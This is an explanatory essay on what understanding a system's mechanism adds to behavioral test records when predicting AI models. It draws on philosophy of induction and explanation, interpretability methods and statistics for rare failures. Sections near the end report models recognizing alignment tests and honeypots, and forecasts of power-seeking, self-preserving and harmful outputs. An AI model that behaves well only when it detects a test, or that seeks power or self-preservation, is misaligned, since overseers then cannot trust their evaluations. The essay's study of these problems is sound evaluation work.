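# What Understanding a System's Mechanism Adds to Evidence from Its Past Behavior

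## Two ways to predict a system, and the terms needed to compare them

People have two main ways to predict what a machine, an organism or a computer program will do. They can look at its past behavior and expect more of the same, or they can find out how it produces that behavior and use this to work out what it will do next. When new cases resemble old ones, the two methods usually agree, and keeping a record of behavior is far less work. The methods may disagree about kinds of cases that nobody has observed. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how far past observations justify predictions about such cases. The question has become practical in artificial intelligence, because developers can test a model extensively without knowing how it works.

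### Two programs with the same record

Suppose two computer programs add whole numbers, and a tester tries both on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Both programs get all 10,000 sums right. One looks up each answer in a table with 10,000 entries. The other adds column by column from the right and carries a 1 whenever a column comes to ten or more. The tester now wants to predict what each program will answer for 457 + 268.

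The test record is the same for both programs, so it can't show how their answers to 457 + 268 will differ. More testing in the same range wouldn't help, because every pair has already been tested. Reading the programs quickly shows what each will do. The table has no entry for 457, so the table program will return an error or whatever its author chose for missing entries. The carrying program will add 7 and 8, write 5 and carry 1; add 5, 6 and 1, write 2 and carry 1; then add 4, 2 and 1 and write 7, giving 725. It has already performed all of these operations on two-digit sums and will repeat them for one more column.

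The test record is *inductive evidence*, meaning observed cases that someone uses to predict unobserved ones on the assumption that they are alike. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives David Hume's example of people who expect a loaf of bread to nourish them because all similar-looking bread has done so before. Hume argued in 1739 that this inference assumes that unobserved instances resemble observed ones, a premise Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle.

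For the adding programs, the premise is safe within limits. If the tester had drawn only 500 of the 10,000 pairs at random and found no errors, it would still be reasonable to expect the right answer to 38 + 61, even if that pair was not among the 500. That sum is *in-distribution*, meaning that it is like the inputs on which the system was trained and tested. The sum 457 + 268 is *out-of-distribution* because it differs systematically from those inputs. As Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, longer sums are a convenient way to draw this line because extra digits make the input bigger without changing the rule.

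Their paper takes its title from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke, the published example most similar to the two programs. In the puzzle, a person who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57. The person's past uses of the word "plus" all fit addition, but they fit "quus" equally well, where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and equals 5 otherwise. Infinitely many such rules fit the same history. Kripke's skeptic goes further than the adding programs require, and denies that any fact about the person's past use makes 125 the right answer. If someone replies that the person has a disposition to add, the skeptic asks how anyone knows that it is not a disposition to quus. For the two programs, the code provides the deciding fact. A tester who reads the code still relies on induction, by assuming that the computer will go on executing instructions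 as it always has, but that assumption is much better supported than a guess about three-digit sums.

### Mechanisms, interventions and counterfactuals

By opening a program the tester gains a *mechanistic explanation*, an account of how a system's parts and their interactions produce its behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers now share: a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions have an organization that makes them responsible for some phenomenon. In the carrying program the parts are the steps that add a column, write a digit and pass on the carry. Their organization matters as much as the steps do. Run the same steps from left to right, and each carry reaches its column after the program has already written the digit there. (People also predict systems by ascribing goals and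 beliefs to them, which gives a *goal-level explanation*; anyone who simply takes both programs to be "trying to add" will expect 725 from both.)

An *intervention* is a change that someone makes to one part of a system from outside, in order to isolate that part's effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the change as "surgical", meaning that any effect must come through the altered part. For example, a falling barometer accompanies storms because air pressure drives both, so moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

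Interventions distinguish the two adding programs even within the range where their records are identical. If we block the carry from the units column to the tens column, the carrying program answers 65 to 27 + 48. In all, 4,500 of the 10,000 sums come out ten too low, while the rest, such as 23 + 45, are still right. Changing one entry in the table program makes only one sum wrong.

The encyclopedia has a general version of this in algebra. Let a quantity X influence Y, and let both influence Z, with U and V standing for outside influences:

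Y = aX + U  
Z = bX + cY + V

Substituting the top equation into the bottom one gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Someone could propose this shorter equation for Z, together with the equation for Y, as the true causal structure. Both proposals imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z, so observation alone cannot distinguish them, but they predict different effects from interventions. Raising Y by one unit from outside changes Z by c under the original equations and leaves Z unchanged under the rewritten ones.

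A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, whereas the test record contains only what did happen. "If the carry had failed, 27 + 48 would have come out as 65" is true of the carrying program but makes no sense for the table program, which has no carry.

### Why the question is live for AI

Like the tester, developers of AI models must judge from tests how a model will act in situations that no test reproduced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap": performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. The report also states that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape detection before release. This problem does not arise with the adding programs. A model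 that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in real use, even in situations that otherwise match the tests.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares a model known only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle. People may have good reason to believe an oracle, such as that it has usually been right, but their reason has nothing to do with the content of what it tells them. The obvious remedy is to look inside the model, as the tester did with the programs. This is much harder with a neural network, because nobody wrote the steps it follows.

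### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a large calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Its basic units are called "neurons" because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, the strength of that connection, and adds up the results. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1, the total is 4. A simple fixed rule then turns the total into the neuron's output. In many networks, this rule replaces negative totals with zero. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a network that processes images, early layers may detect edges and later ones may combine these into faces. The values the network calculates along the way are its *activations*. They are recalculated for every input, while the weights stay fixed once training is over.

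Most leading AI models are *transformers*, a type of network well suited to text. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes what follows as a set of parallel streams, one for each token position. At each layer, components use numbers from the streams and add their results back in. Blocks of neurons do this separately at each position, while *attention heads* move information between positions. A head calculates how much each position should draw on the others, then brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. In "The Colosseum is in", a head can bring information about the Colosseum to the position of "in", where the model has to produce the next word. At the end, the model converts the last position's stream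 into a score for each possible next token, and "Rome" should score high.

Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, so the model's first guesses are worthless. A training program shows the model a stretch of text, compares its scores with the token that really came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an immense amount of text. No one writes a carrying step or a table into the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that networks "aren't built; they're grown." Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

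This kind of training favors whatever computation gives good outputs on the training text. A network that has learned sums up to 99 might therefore contain something like the table, something like carrying, a mixture of the two, or a method no person would have thought of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, where counting starts again from zero after a fixed number, like hours on a clock. People might do this with simple carries, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers using waves.

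Researchers can inspect every weight in the network and repeat any run exactly. They can also give it 457 + 268 and see its answer, but that adds only one more example to the record of its behavior, and nobody can test a model in advance on every input it will receive. They still lack a description of the network at a level where a person could follow the steps and work out the result. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that looks for such descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. A *circuit* is a set of parts that researchers propose as the mechanism of one particular behavior.

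### Ablation and activation patching

Much of the checking consists of interventions. In an *ablation*, researchers remove or neutralize a component and see what changes, as the tester did by blocking the carry. The crudest method is to overwrite the component's activations with zeros. Another is to overwrite them with their average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

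*Activation patching* replaces a component's value on one input with its value on another. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats it as the main causal technique in the field. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the Louvre prompt and save the activations. Then they run the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one component's activations with the saved ones. If the score for "Paris" goes up and the score for "Rome" goes down, that component helped process the landmark. They repeat this for every component of interest.

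Patching is more selective than ablation. A component may also contribute to the sentence being in English or being a statement about a place, and ablation disturbs those properties too. Patching leaves them unchanged because both prompts share them. Pairing the Colosseum sentence with an Italian version would instead locate the parts that deal with language. The direction of copying also matters. Copying from a run that has the behavior into one that doesn't shows which activations are enough to restore it, while copying the other way shows which ones the behavior needs, and neither result implies the other.

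Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose using "activation patch" as a synonym for "interchange intervention", but note that some researchers also count ablations as patching. In this report, patching does not include ablation.

### Three questions that people run together

The claim that understanding a network helps to predict it can mean different things. One is that a full and correct explanation would help. This is plainly true for the adding programs. For a large network, it depends on whether the explanation could be short enough to use, since one as long as the list of weights would be no improvement on running the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly treat explanations as a kind of compression. They also explicitly state the conjecture on which the field depends, that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalize.

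Whether a partial explanation helps depends on which part is missing. Suppose the tester has learned that a program carries digits but has not seen where it stops. If the program adds only the last two columns, it will ignore the 4 and the 2 in 457 + 268 and answer 125. The tester's explanation was true, but the prediction of 725 is off by 600. By contrast, someone who has seen only that the table ends at 99 can predict the table program's failure without reading any entries. What counts as partial also depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a maxim that people interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct division into parts.

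Test results alone may not show which explanation of a system is right. If we couldn't read the program's code, all 10,000 test results would fit the explanation that it carries digits and the explanation that it looks up answers in the table equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. In this report, *faithfulness* means how closely an explanation matches the computation the network actually performs.

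Odd cases and patterns of breakdown in a system's behavior can still be signs of a particular algorithm, and Williams and colleagues recommend studying them. If an addition program's rare wrong answers were all ten too low, for example, a faulty carry would be a good guess. Interventions test such a guess more directly, but researchers run them on a limited set of inputs, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results don't show how a model behaves on other prompts. Someone who checks an explanation on two-digit sums and then relies on it for 457 + 268 assumes that the network handles the longer sum in the same way.

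## What a record of past behavior supports by itself

A good record can support precise predictions about a system even if nobody knows how it works. Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 test questions and it fails none of them. Its failure rate could still be above zero, since a model that fails once in a million questions would probably pass too. But a model that fails once in a hundred would almost certainly have failed at least one, so the developer can rule out high failure rates and easily calculate the highest rate that is still plausible.

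### A clean record and the rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails any one question, and assume that each question is a separate random draw from all those it might face. The chance of passing one question is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.1%, the model would have had about one chance in 22,000 of passing all 10,000 questions. If p were 0.01%, it would have had a 37% chance, so a clean record would be no surprise. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate for which the chance of a clean record is 5%:

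(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05  
n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.03% or higher, a clean record would occur at most one time in twenty.

A rate of 0.03% still allows 300 failures in a million uses. The developer would need three million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. This kind of testing works well for common failures, but ruling out rare ones takes far more tests.

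The rule holds only for cases that come from the same source as the tests. If a tester draws 500 of the 10,000 two-digit sums at random and finds no errors, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is about 60 wrong sums. This limit applies to both the program that carries digits and the one that looks up answers in a table. It does not apply to three-digit sums, on which the table program always fails. The tests also have to be independent, since 10,000 rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than one test.

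### Which regularity to project

The rule of three is pure mathematics, but a developer who applies it to next month's questions also relies on the Uniformity Principle in statistical form. The developer assumes that those questions, and the model's way of handling them, will be like those in the test.

Hume's problem is how to justify that premise. Logic alone can't do it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that bread has always nourished people and will poison them tomorrow. The premise's past success can't justify it either, because expecting that success to continue already assumes the premise. Hume concluded that there is no way out of this circle, but he accepted that everyone makes such inferences and has to. No later justification has won general agreement. Someone who reads a program's code also relies on induction, so the problem gives no reason to prefer explanations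 to records.

Nelson Goodman found a different difficulty, which remains even if we grant that the future will resemble the past. Things can resemble each other in many respects, and we have to choose one. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue." An object is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, such as the start of 2030, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same stones are evidence that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. But the first emerald dug up in 2030 will be green if the first generalization is true and blue if the second is.

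Whether a color word needs a date in its definition depends on which language we start from. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" contains a date and "green" doesn't. He added a second word, "bleen", for objects that are observed before the date and are blue, or are not observed before then and are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define our words. They would explain "green" as "grue if someone observes it before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

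Goodman's own solution was that we should prefer words like "green" because people have used them in many successful predictions. He called such words *entrenched*. This appeals to another record, the history of how people have made predictions, and I doubt—

useful as it is for emeralds—that it helps much with a new kind of system, for which people have no such history. Other philosophers look to facts about the subject matter, such as the chemistry of emeralds, as John Norton does in the material theory of induction.

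The two adding programs pose the same problem, since "it adds correctly" and "it adds correctly up to 99" fit the same record.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Past behavior can still support forecasts of behavior that no one has observed. The rule of three uses only whether each test passed or failed, but tests of a language model can provide more information. The model picks its words partly at random, so a question it refuses 99 times may get a harmful answer on the hundredth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its *elicitation probability*. They measure this probability for a small set of queries and use the highest values to forecast the highest values in a much larger set.

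Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a 0.0001 probability of eliciting the behavior, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.01 probability. A developer who ran each query once would probably see no failures. But the probability rises from 0.0001 to its square root, 0.01, when we look at queries that are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the top query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.1, and the top query in 100,000 will produce the behavior about one time in three.

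The general method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the method assumes a straight-line relationship:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

When only one query in n scores above ψ, S(ψ) is 1/n, so −log n = aψ + b and ψ rises linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. They chose this line over the many other curves that would fit ten points because, under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and one of them, the Gumbel, gives this line.

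For their main experiments, they had a model write queries asking how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also used a "log-normal" method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in each test set, including those of typical queries as well as extreme ones. They also forecast whether models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

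| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, test sets of 1,000 | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, test sets of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of standing instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, though many of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts for the highest probability came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

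Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact answer or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. They correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would pass 0.5 75% of the time. The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence about real conduct, since a model may choose one option on a test and act differently in an open-ended task.

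These forecasts concern failures that had not yet occurred. Unlike estimates that researchers deduce from a network's weights, they require no account of how the model produces its answers. They do assume, as Jones and colleagues state, that the larger set of queries comes from the same source as the test set. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this assumption fails, but they note that attackers may adapt their queries to a model and that users may put it to new uses. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the tests, while models in public use receive billions a day.

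### A trend that broke

Forecasts of progress can't rely on repeated draws from one source, because developers change the training process between models. A recent example concerns *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51.

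*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's own loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same body of OpenAI code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fits two connected straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Someone who extended the old line at the end of 2025 would have predicted a year for progress that took about seven weeks at the new rate.

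The exact ratio depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Thezvi thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

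If the break is real, the next forecast depends on its cause. Thezvi takes the figures as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a less dramatic cause: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. That backlog would run out, so loss should eventually fall more slowly again. Both explanations fit the same 13 models, so a forecaster needs to know what happened inside OpenAI to choose between them. Extending the latest line assumes that the first explanation is right.

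A forecaster who predicted loss correctly could still be wrong about what models can do. thezvi finds little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later stages of training greatly improved the models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which can raise test scores with little change in loss. The reverse also happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss showed a break that, according to Techkoll, did not appear in two broad indices of capability.

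### When a system recognizes the test

Jones and colleagues' forecasts and the rule of three both depend on a model responding to a test question as it would to the same question in real use. That assumption has become harder to defend. In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026), METR researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often detected a fake-looking setting or a "honeypot", a tempting chance to misbehave that testers had set up as a trap.

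A model could recognize a test without behaving differently in it. But if it does behave differently, its clean record is much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose that it recognizes 99 of every 100 tests and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 clean tests, only about 100 then show how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test. The rule of three gives a limit of 3/100 for those cases, so the developer can exclude only failure rates above 3%, instead of 0.03%. If the model recognizes every test, the record sets no limit on its failure rate when it sees no sign of one.

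A record of good behavior on tests the model recognized fits "it behaves well" and "it behaves well when it recognizes a test" equally well, which is a practical form of Goodman's problem. Without evidence from inside the model, developers can still make tests harder to recognize or collect cases from real use. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probabilities while a model is in service, which would make differences between test queries and real ones matter less. But the developer would then learn about failures after release, when they can already do harm.

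## Philosophical arguments that explanation supports prediction in new cases

Many philosophers have thought that explanations provide information about new cases that records lack, because whatever accounts for the observed cases usually has consequences for others. Galileo's work on projectiles is an early example. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon shoots farthest when its barrel points upward at 45 degrees. Galileo derived this fact from general laws of motion. The same laws implied that shots at angles equally far above and below 45 degrees, such as 40 and 50, travel the same distance. Galileo remarked that perhaps nobody had ever observed this.

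### Hempel's symmetry thesis

The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), took Galileo's case as typical. He held that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. One example comes from John Dewey, who noticed while washing dishes that soap bubbles came out from under hot glasses standing upside down on a plate, grew, and then shrank back. The hot glass had warmed the cool air inside, so the air expanded, and it contracted again as the glass cooled. Anyone who had combined the laws about heat and gases with the facts about the glasses beforehand could have predicted what the bubbles would do.

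Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know the outcome. Philosophers came to call this the *symmetry thesis*. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Heather Douglas writes that on this view explanations are "merely late predictions".

Hempel also described how an explanation can apply to new cases. A lift pump can't raise water more than about 34 feet above the surface of a well. Torricelli explained this by the weight of the air, which presses on the water in the well and pushes it up the pipe until the water column presses back equally hard. This explanation led to two predictions about conditions that records of water pumps didn't cover. First, mercury is about 14 times as dense as water, so the air should support a mercury column only 34/14 feet high, or a little under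 two and a half feet. Torricelli confirmed this by experiment. Second, the column should be shorter at high altitude, where there is less air overhead. Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this by carrying a mercury column up the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France.

Torricelli's mercury column is a barometer, and barometers are a problem for the symmetry thesis. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, and with a suitable general rule we can deduce the storm from it in the form Hempel required of an explanation. But it doesn't explain the storm, which would come even if someone had destroyed every barometer, as Siegel and Craver point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (2023). Hempel discussed a similar case, the small white spots in the mouth that are an early sign of measles, and accepted that a good prediction may not be an explanation.

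In ordinary weather, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only that storms follow a falling barometer. But the mercury also falls when a climber carries a barometer up the Puy de Dôme, and no storm follows. A climber who knows only the rule will wrongly expect one, while a climber who knows that the mercury balances the weight of the air can work out when the rule is reliable.

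Hempel still defended the other half of the thesis, that every good explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known all its premises in time. Strong ultraviolet light explains some skin cancers, but exposure often doesn't lead to cancer, so a doctor who knows only about the exposure can't predict the disease. Hempel replied that the full explanation also includes the patient's sensitivity to radiation. If the only test for sensitivity is whether cancer develops, the doctor learns that premise too late to predict the disease. Hempel called such explanations *self-evidencing*. They can be correct but useless for forecasting until someone finds an independent test.

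### Woodward's account and invariance

By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis, according to Douglas. James Woodward's later account keeps the connection with unobserved cases but doesn't require laws. To explain an outcome, on this account, is to show how it would have been different if someone had intervened on the things it depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on the amounts of water X₁ and fertilizer X₂ that it receives:

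Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

U stands for unknown influences. The equation explains the plant's height if adding ΔX₁ of water and ΔX₂ of fertilizer would change the height by about a₁ΔX₁ + a₂ΔX₂.

The equation is not a law of nature, and it fails if the gardener pours on most of the season's water on the last day. A relationship is *invariant* if it keeps holding when other conditions change, and Woodward holds that a relationship explains only to the extent that it is invariant. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), he stresses that invariance comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates this with Hooke's law for springs, F = −kX, where X is how far the spring is stretched and F is the force pulling it back. The law holds until the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far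 wider range of conditions, though it also fails where general relativistic effects become important.

This account gives a partial answer to Goodman's problem of choosing among the patterns that fit a record. Galileo's law of fall relates the height h of a drop, in meters, to the time t it takes, in seconds: h = 4.9t². Hitchcock and Woodward show how to build a rival that agrees with it at any chosen heights. For drops from 1 and 2 meters, the rival could be:

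h + (h − 1)(h − 2) = 4.9t²

The extra term is zero at both heights, so no drop from 1 or 2 meters can distinguish the two laws. For a drop from 10 meters, Galileo's law gives 1.4 seconds and the rival gives 4.1. Hitchcock and Woodward reject such rivals because an explanatory relationship has to hold for every value near the actual one. A drop from 1.5 meters would show that this rival is wrong, since Galileo's law gives 0.55 seconds and the rival gives 0.51. But the requirement excludes only rivals that fail near the tested values. A law might match Galileo's up to 100 meters and differ from it above that, much as the table program adds correctly up to 99.

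Calling a relationship "invariant" doesn't help anyone find out how far it extends. To call Galileo's law of fall invariant on Mars is only to assert that it holds there, which is false. Galileo's law assumes the Earth's mass and radius, whereas Newton's laws include a planet's mass and radius as variables, so we can put in the values for Mars and calculate how objects fall there. Hitchcock and Woodward consider including such conditions as variables perhaps the most fundamental way in which one explanation can be deeper than another. Computer scientists have since worked out formally when a causal effect measured in one population carries over to another.

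As Hitchcock and Woodward concede, rules drawn directly from data in biology and the social sciences often describe their own domain more accurately than deeper theories do. A forecaster who expects only familiar cases may do well to prefer such a rule.

### A pendulum on the Moon

How much an explanation can add is easy to see with a pendulum. Hang a weight on a string of length L and pull it aside by a small angle θ. Gravity, whose strength is g, accelerates the weight back along its arc by g sin θ, which for small angles is almost exactly gθ. The distance along the arc is Lθ, so

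L d²θ/dt² = −gθ

The solution is a regular swing back and forth, and each full swing takes the time

T = 2π√(L/g)

The mass of the weight does not appear in the formula. On Earth, g is about 9.81 meters per second squared, so a one-meter pendulum has a period of about 2.0 seconds. The Moon has 1/81 of the Earth's mass and 0.273 times its radius. Since surface gravity is proportional to mass divided by radius squared, lunar gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, or 1.62 meters per second squared. The formula gives a period of about 4.9 seconds for the same pendulum on the Moon.

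Suppose an observer has no formula but has timed a million swings of this pendulum in one laboratory. Gravity never varied there, so nothing in the record shows that it matters. The natural forecast for the Moon is therefore 2.0 seconds. A second observer might take the pendulum to the equator and the poles, where g ranges from about 9.78 to 9.83, and find that the period falls from 2.009 to 2.004 seconds as gravity increases. Extending a straight line through these measurements to the Moon's gravity gives 2.8 seconds, which moves the forecast in the right direction but is still two seconds short. Over the Earth's narrow range, the straight line and the true curve differ by less than a hundred-thousandth of a second, so the observer can't tell by ordinary timing which one to extend.

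A pendulum on Earth can imitate one on the Moon. If a pendulum on a light rod swings in a plane only 9.5 degrees from horizontal, the part of gravity that pulls it back is about 1.62 m/s², and its period is about 4.9 seconds. So data from Earth can include the period a pendulum would have on the Moon. But an observer would need the explanation, or something close to it, to know that this tilted pendulum, rather than the million upright swings, is evidence about the Moon.

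### Facts that license an induction

John Norton's material theory of induction generalizes this kind of dependence. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2024) holds that facts about a subject, rather than universal rules, justify inductive inferences about it. For example, if a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can expect all bismuth to do so, but if a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, we can't expect the same of all wax. The two inferences have the same form, but the facts of chemistry justify only the first, because samples of an element generally share a melting point, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

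On this theory, an explanation also shows which predictions a record of past behavior does not support. The fact that gravity in the laboratory hardly changes justifies using the million past swings to predict the next one, but not to predict how the pendulum would swing on the Moon.

Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, make a similar argument about biology. Thomas Hunt Morgan worked out patterns of heredity in laboratory fruit flies and applied them to other species. They suggest his reason was that other organisms probably had similar mechanisms of heredity. Biologists can now add that such mechanisms are very old, and that species tend to share what they inherited from distant common ancestors. Some philosophers would instead justify Morgan's inference by saying that the patterns were stable. Craver and Kaiser object that "stable" only means that the patterns hold elsewhere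 too, which is what Morgan needed a reason to believe.

Facts may not settle every question about induction. In *The Facts of the Matter*, a critique of Norton, Steel (2005) argues that the main theories of induction disagree about its proper standards and aims, which are matters of judgment. For instance, chemists can establish that bismuth samples are alike, but their findings don't settle how sure we should be before we rely on that likeness.

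### Inferring the explanation

People often don't know a system's mechanism and have to infer it from the behavior they want to explain. Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that they do this by *inference to the best explanation*, accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals. He regarded ordinary induction as a special case of this kind of inference.

The philosopher Peter Lipton, whose work Douglas discusses, gives the example of air force pilots who flew worse after praise and better after criticism. Lipton thinks regression to the mean explains this better than an effect of the instructors' comments. A more ordinary flight usually follows an unusually good or bad one, whatever anyone says to the pilot. Both explanations fit the record, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if the instructors stopped commenting. The pattern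 should disappear if the comments caused it, and continue if it is regression to the mean.

Lipton distinguishes the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding. The likeliest is often too vague to be useful. For example, the planet has almost certainly warmed recently because something about it is changing. The explanation that greenhouse gases are retaining more infrared radiation is riskier but much more informative. Lipton prefers lovely explanations and tries to show that they are also good guides to the truth, though Douglas notes that Lipton admits the argument is incomplete.

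Douglas proposes a more modest reason to want explanations. They help people think of new predictions to test. Douglas requires only that an explanation lead to predictions about other events, whereas Hempel required it to imply the event it explains. Rudyard Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails because nothing testable follows from it. An explanation can also help people find what went wrong when a prediction fails. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted because of an unknown planet, Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but in that case physicists eventually had to replace Newton's law of gravitation.

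John Wentworth made a related argument on the forum LessWrong in 2019 for *gears-level* models, which represent a system's internal parts and not just its inputs and outputs. Wentworth compares them to capital investments because they take more work to build than a model of behavior alone, but people can reuse them when conditions change. This is a reason to expect some benefit from understanding a system, but how much depends on how often conditions change. A forecaster who never meets a new kind of case may not benefit enough to justify the extra work.

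### The objection that mechanisms rest on induction too

People learn about mechanisms by observation, so an explanation may seem only to replace one induction with several. If a million swings of a pendulum on Earth can't justify a claim about how it would swing on the Moon, it isn't obvious why observations of falling stones and orbiting planets can.

The usual reply is that people have tested the parts of a mechanism in many more settings than the whole. For example, we can know the strength of the moon's gravity from the orbits of spacecraft, without anyone hanging a pendulum there. In the carrying program from the first section, each step takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps. If we treat missing digits as zeros, each of these steps occurred at least 45 times in the tester's 10,000 sums. The tester never tried 990,000 of the million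 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, but adding them takes only the same 200 steps. The tester therefore only has to assume that these steps will also work in a third column, rather than that untried sums will go like tried ones, and someone can check that assumption in the code.

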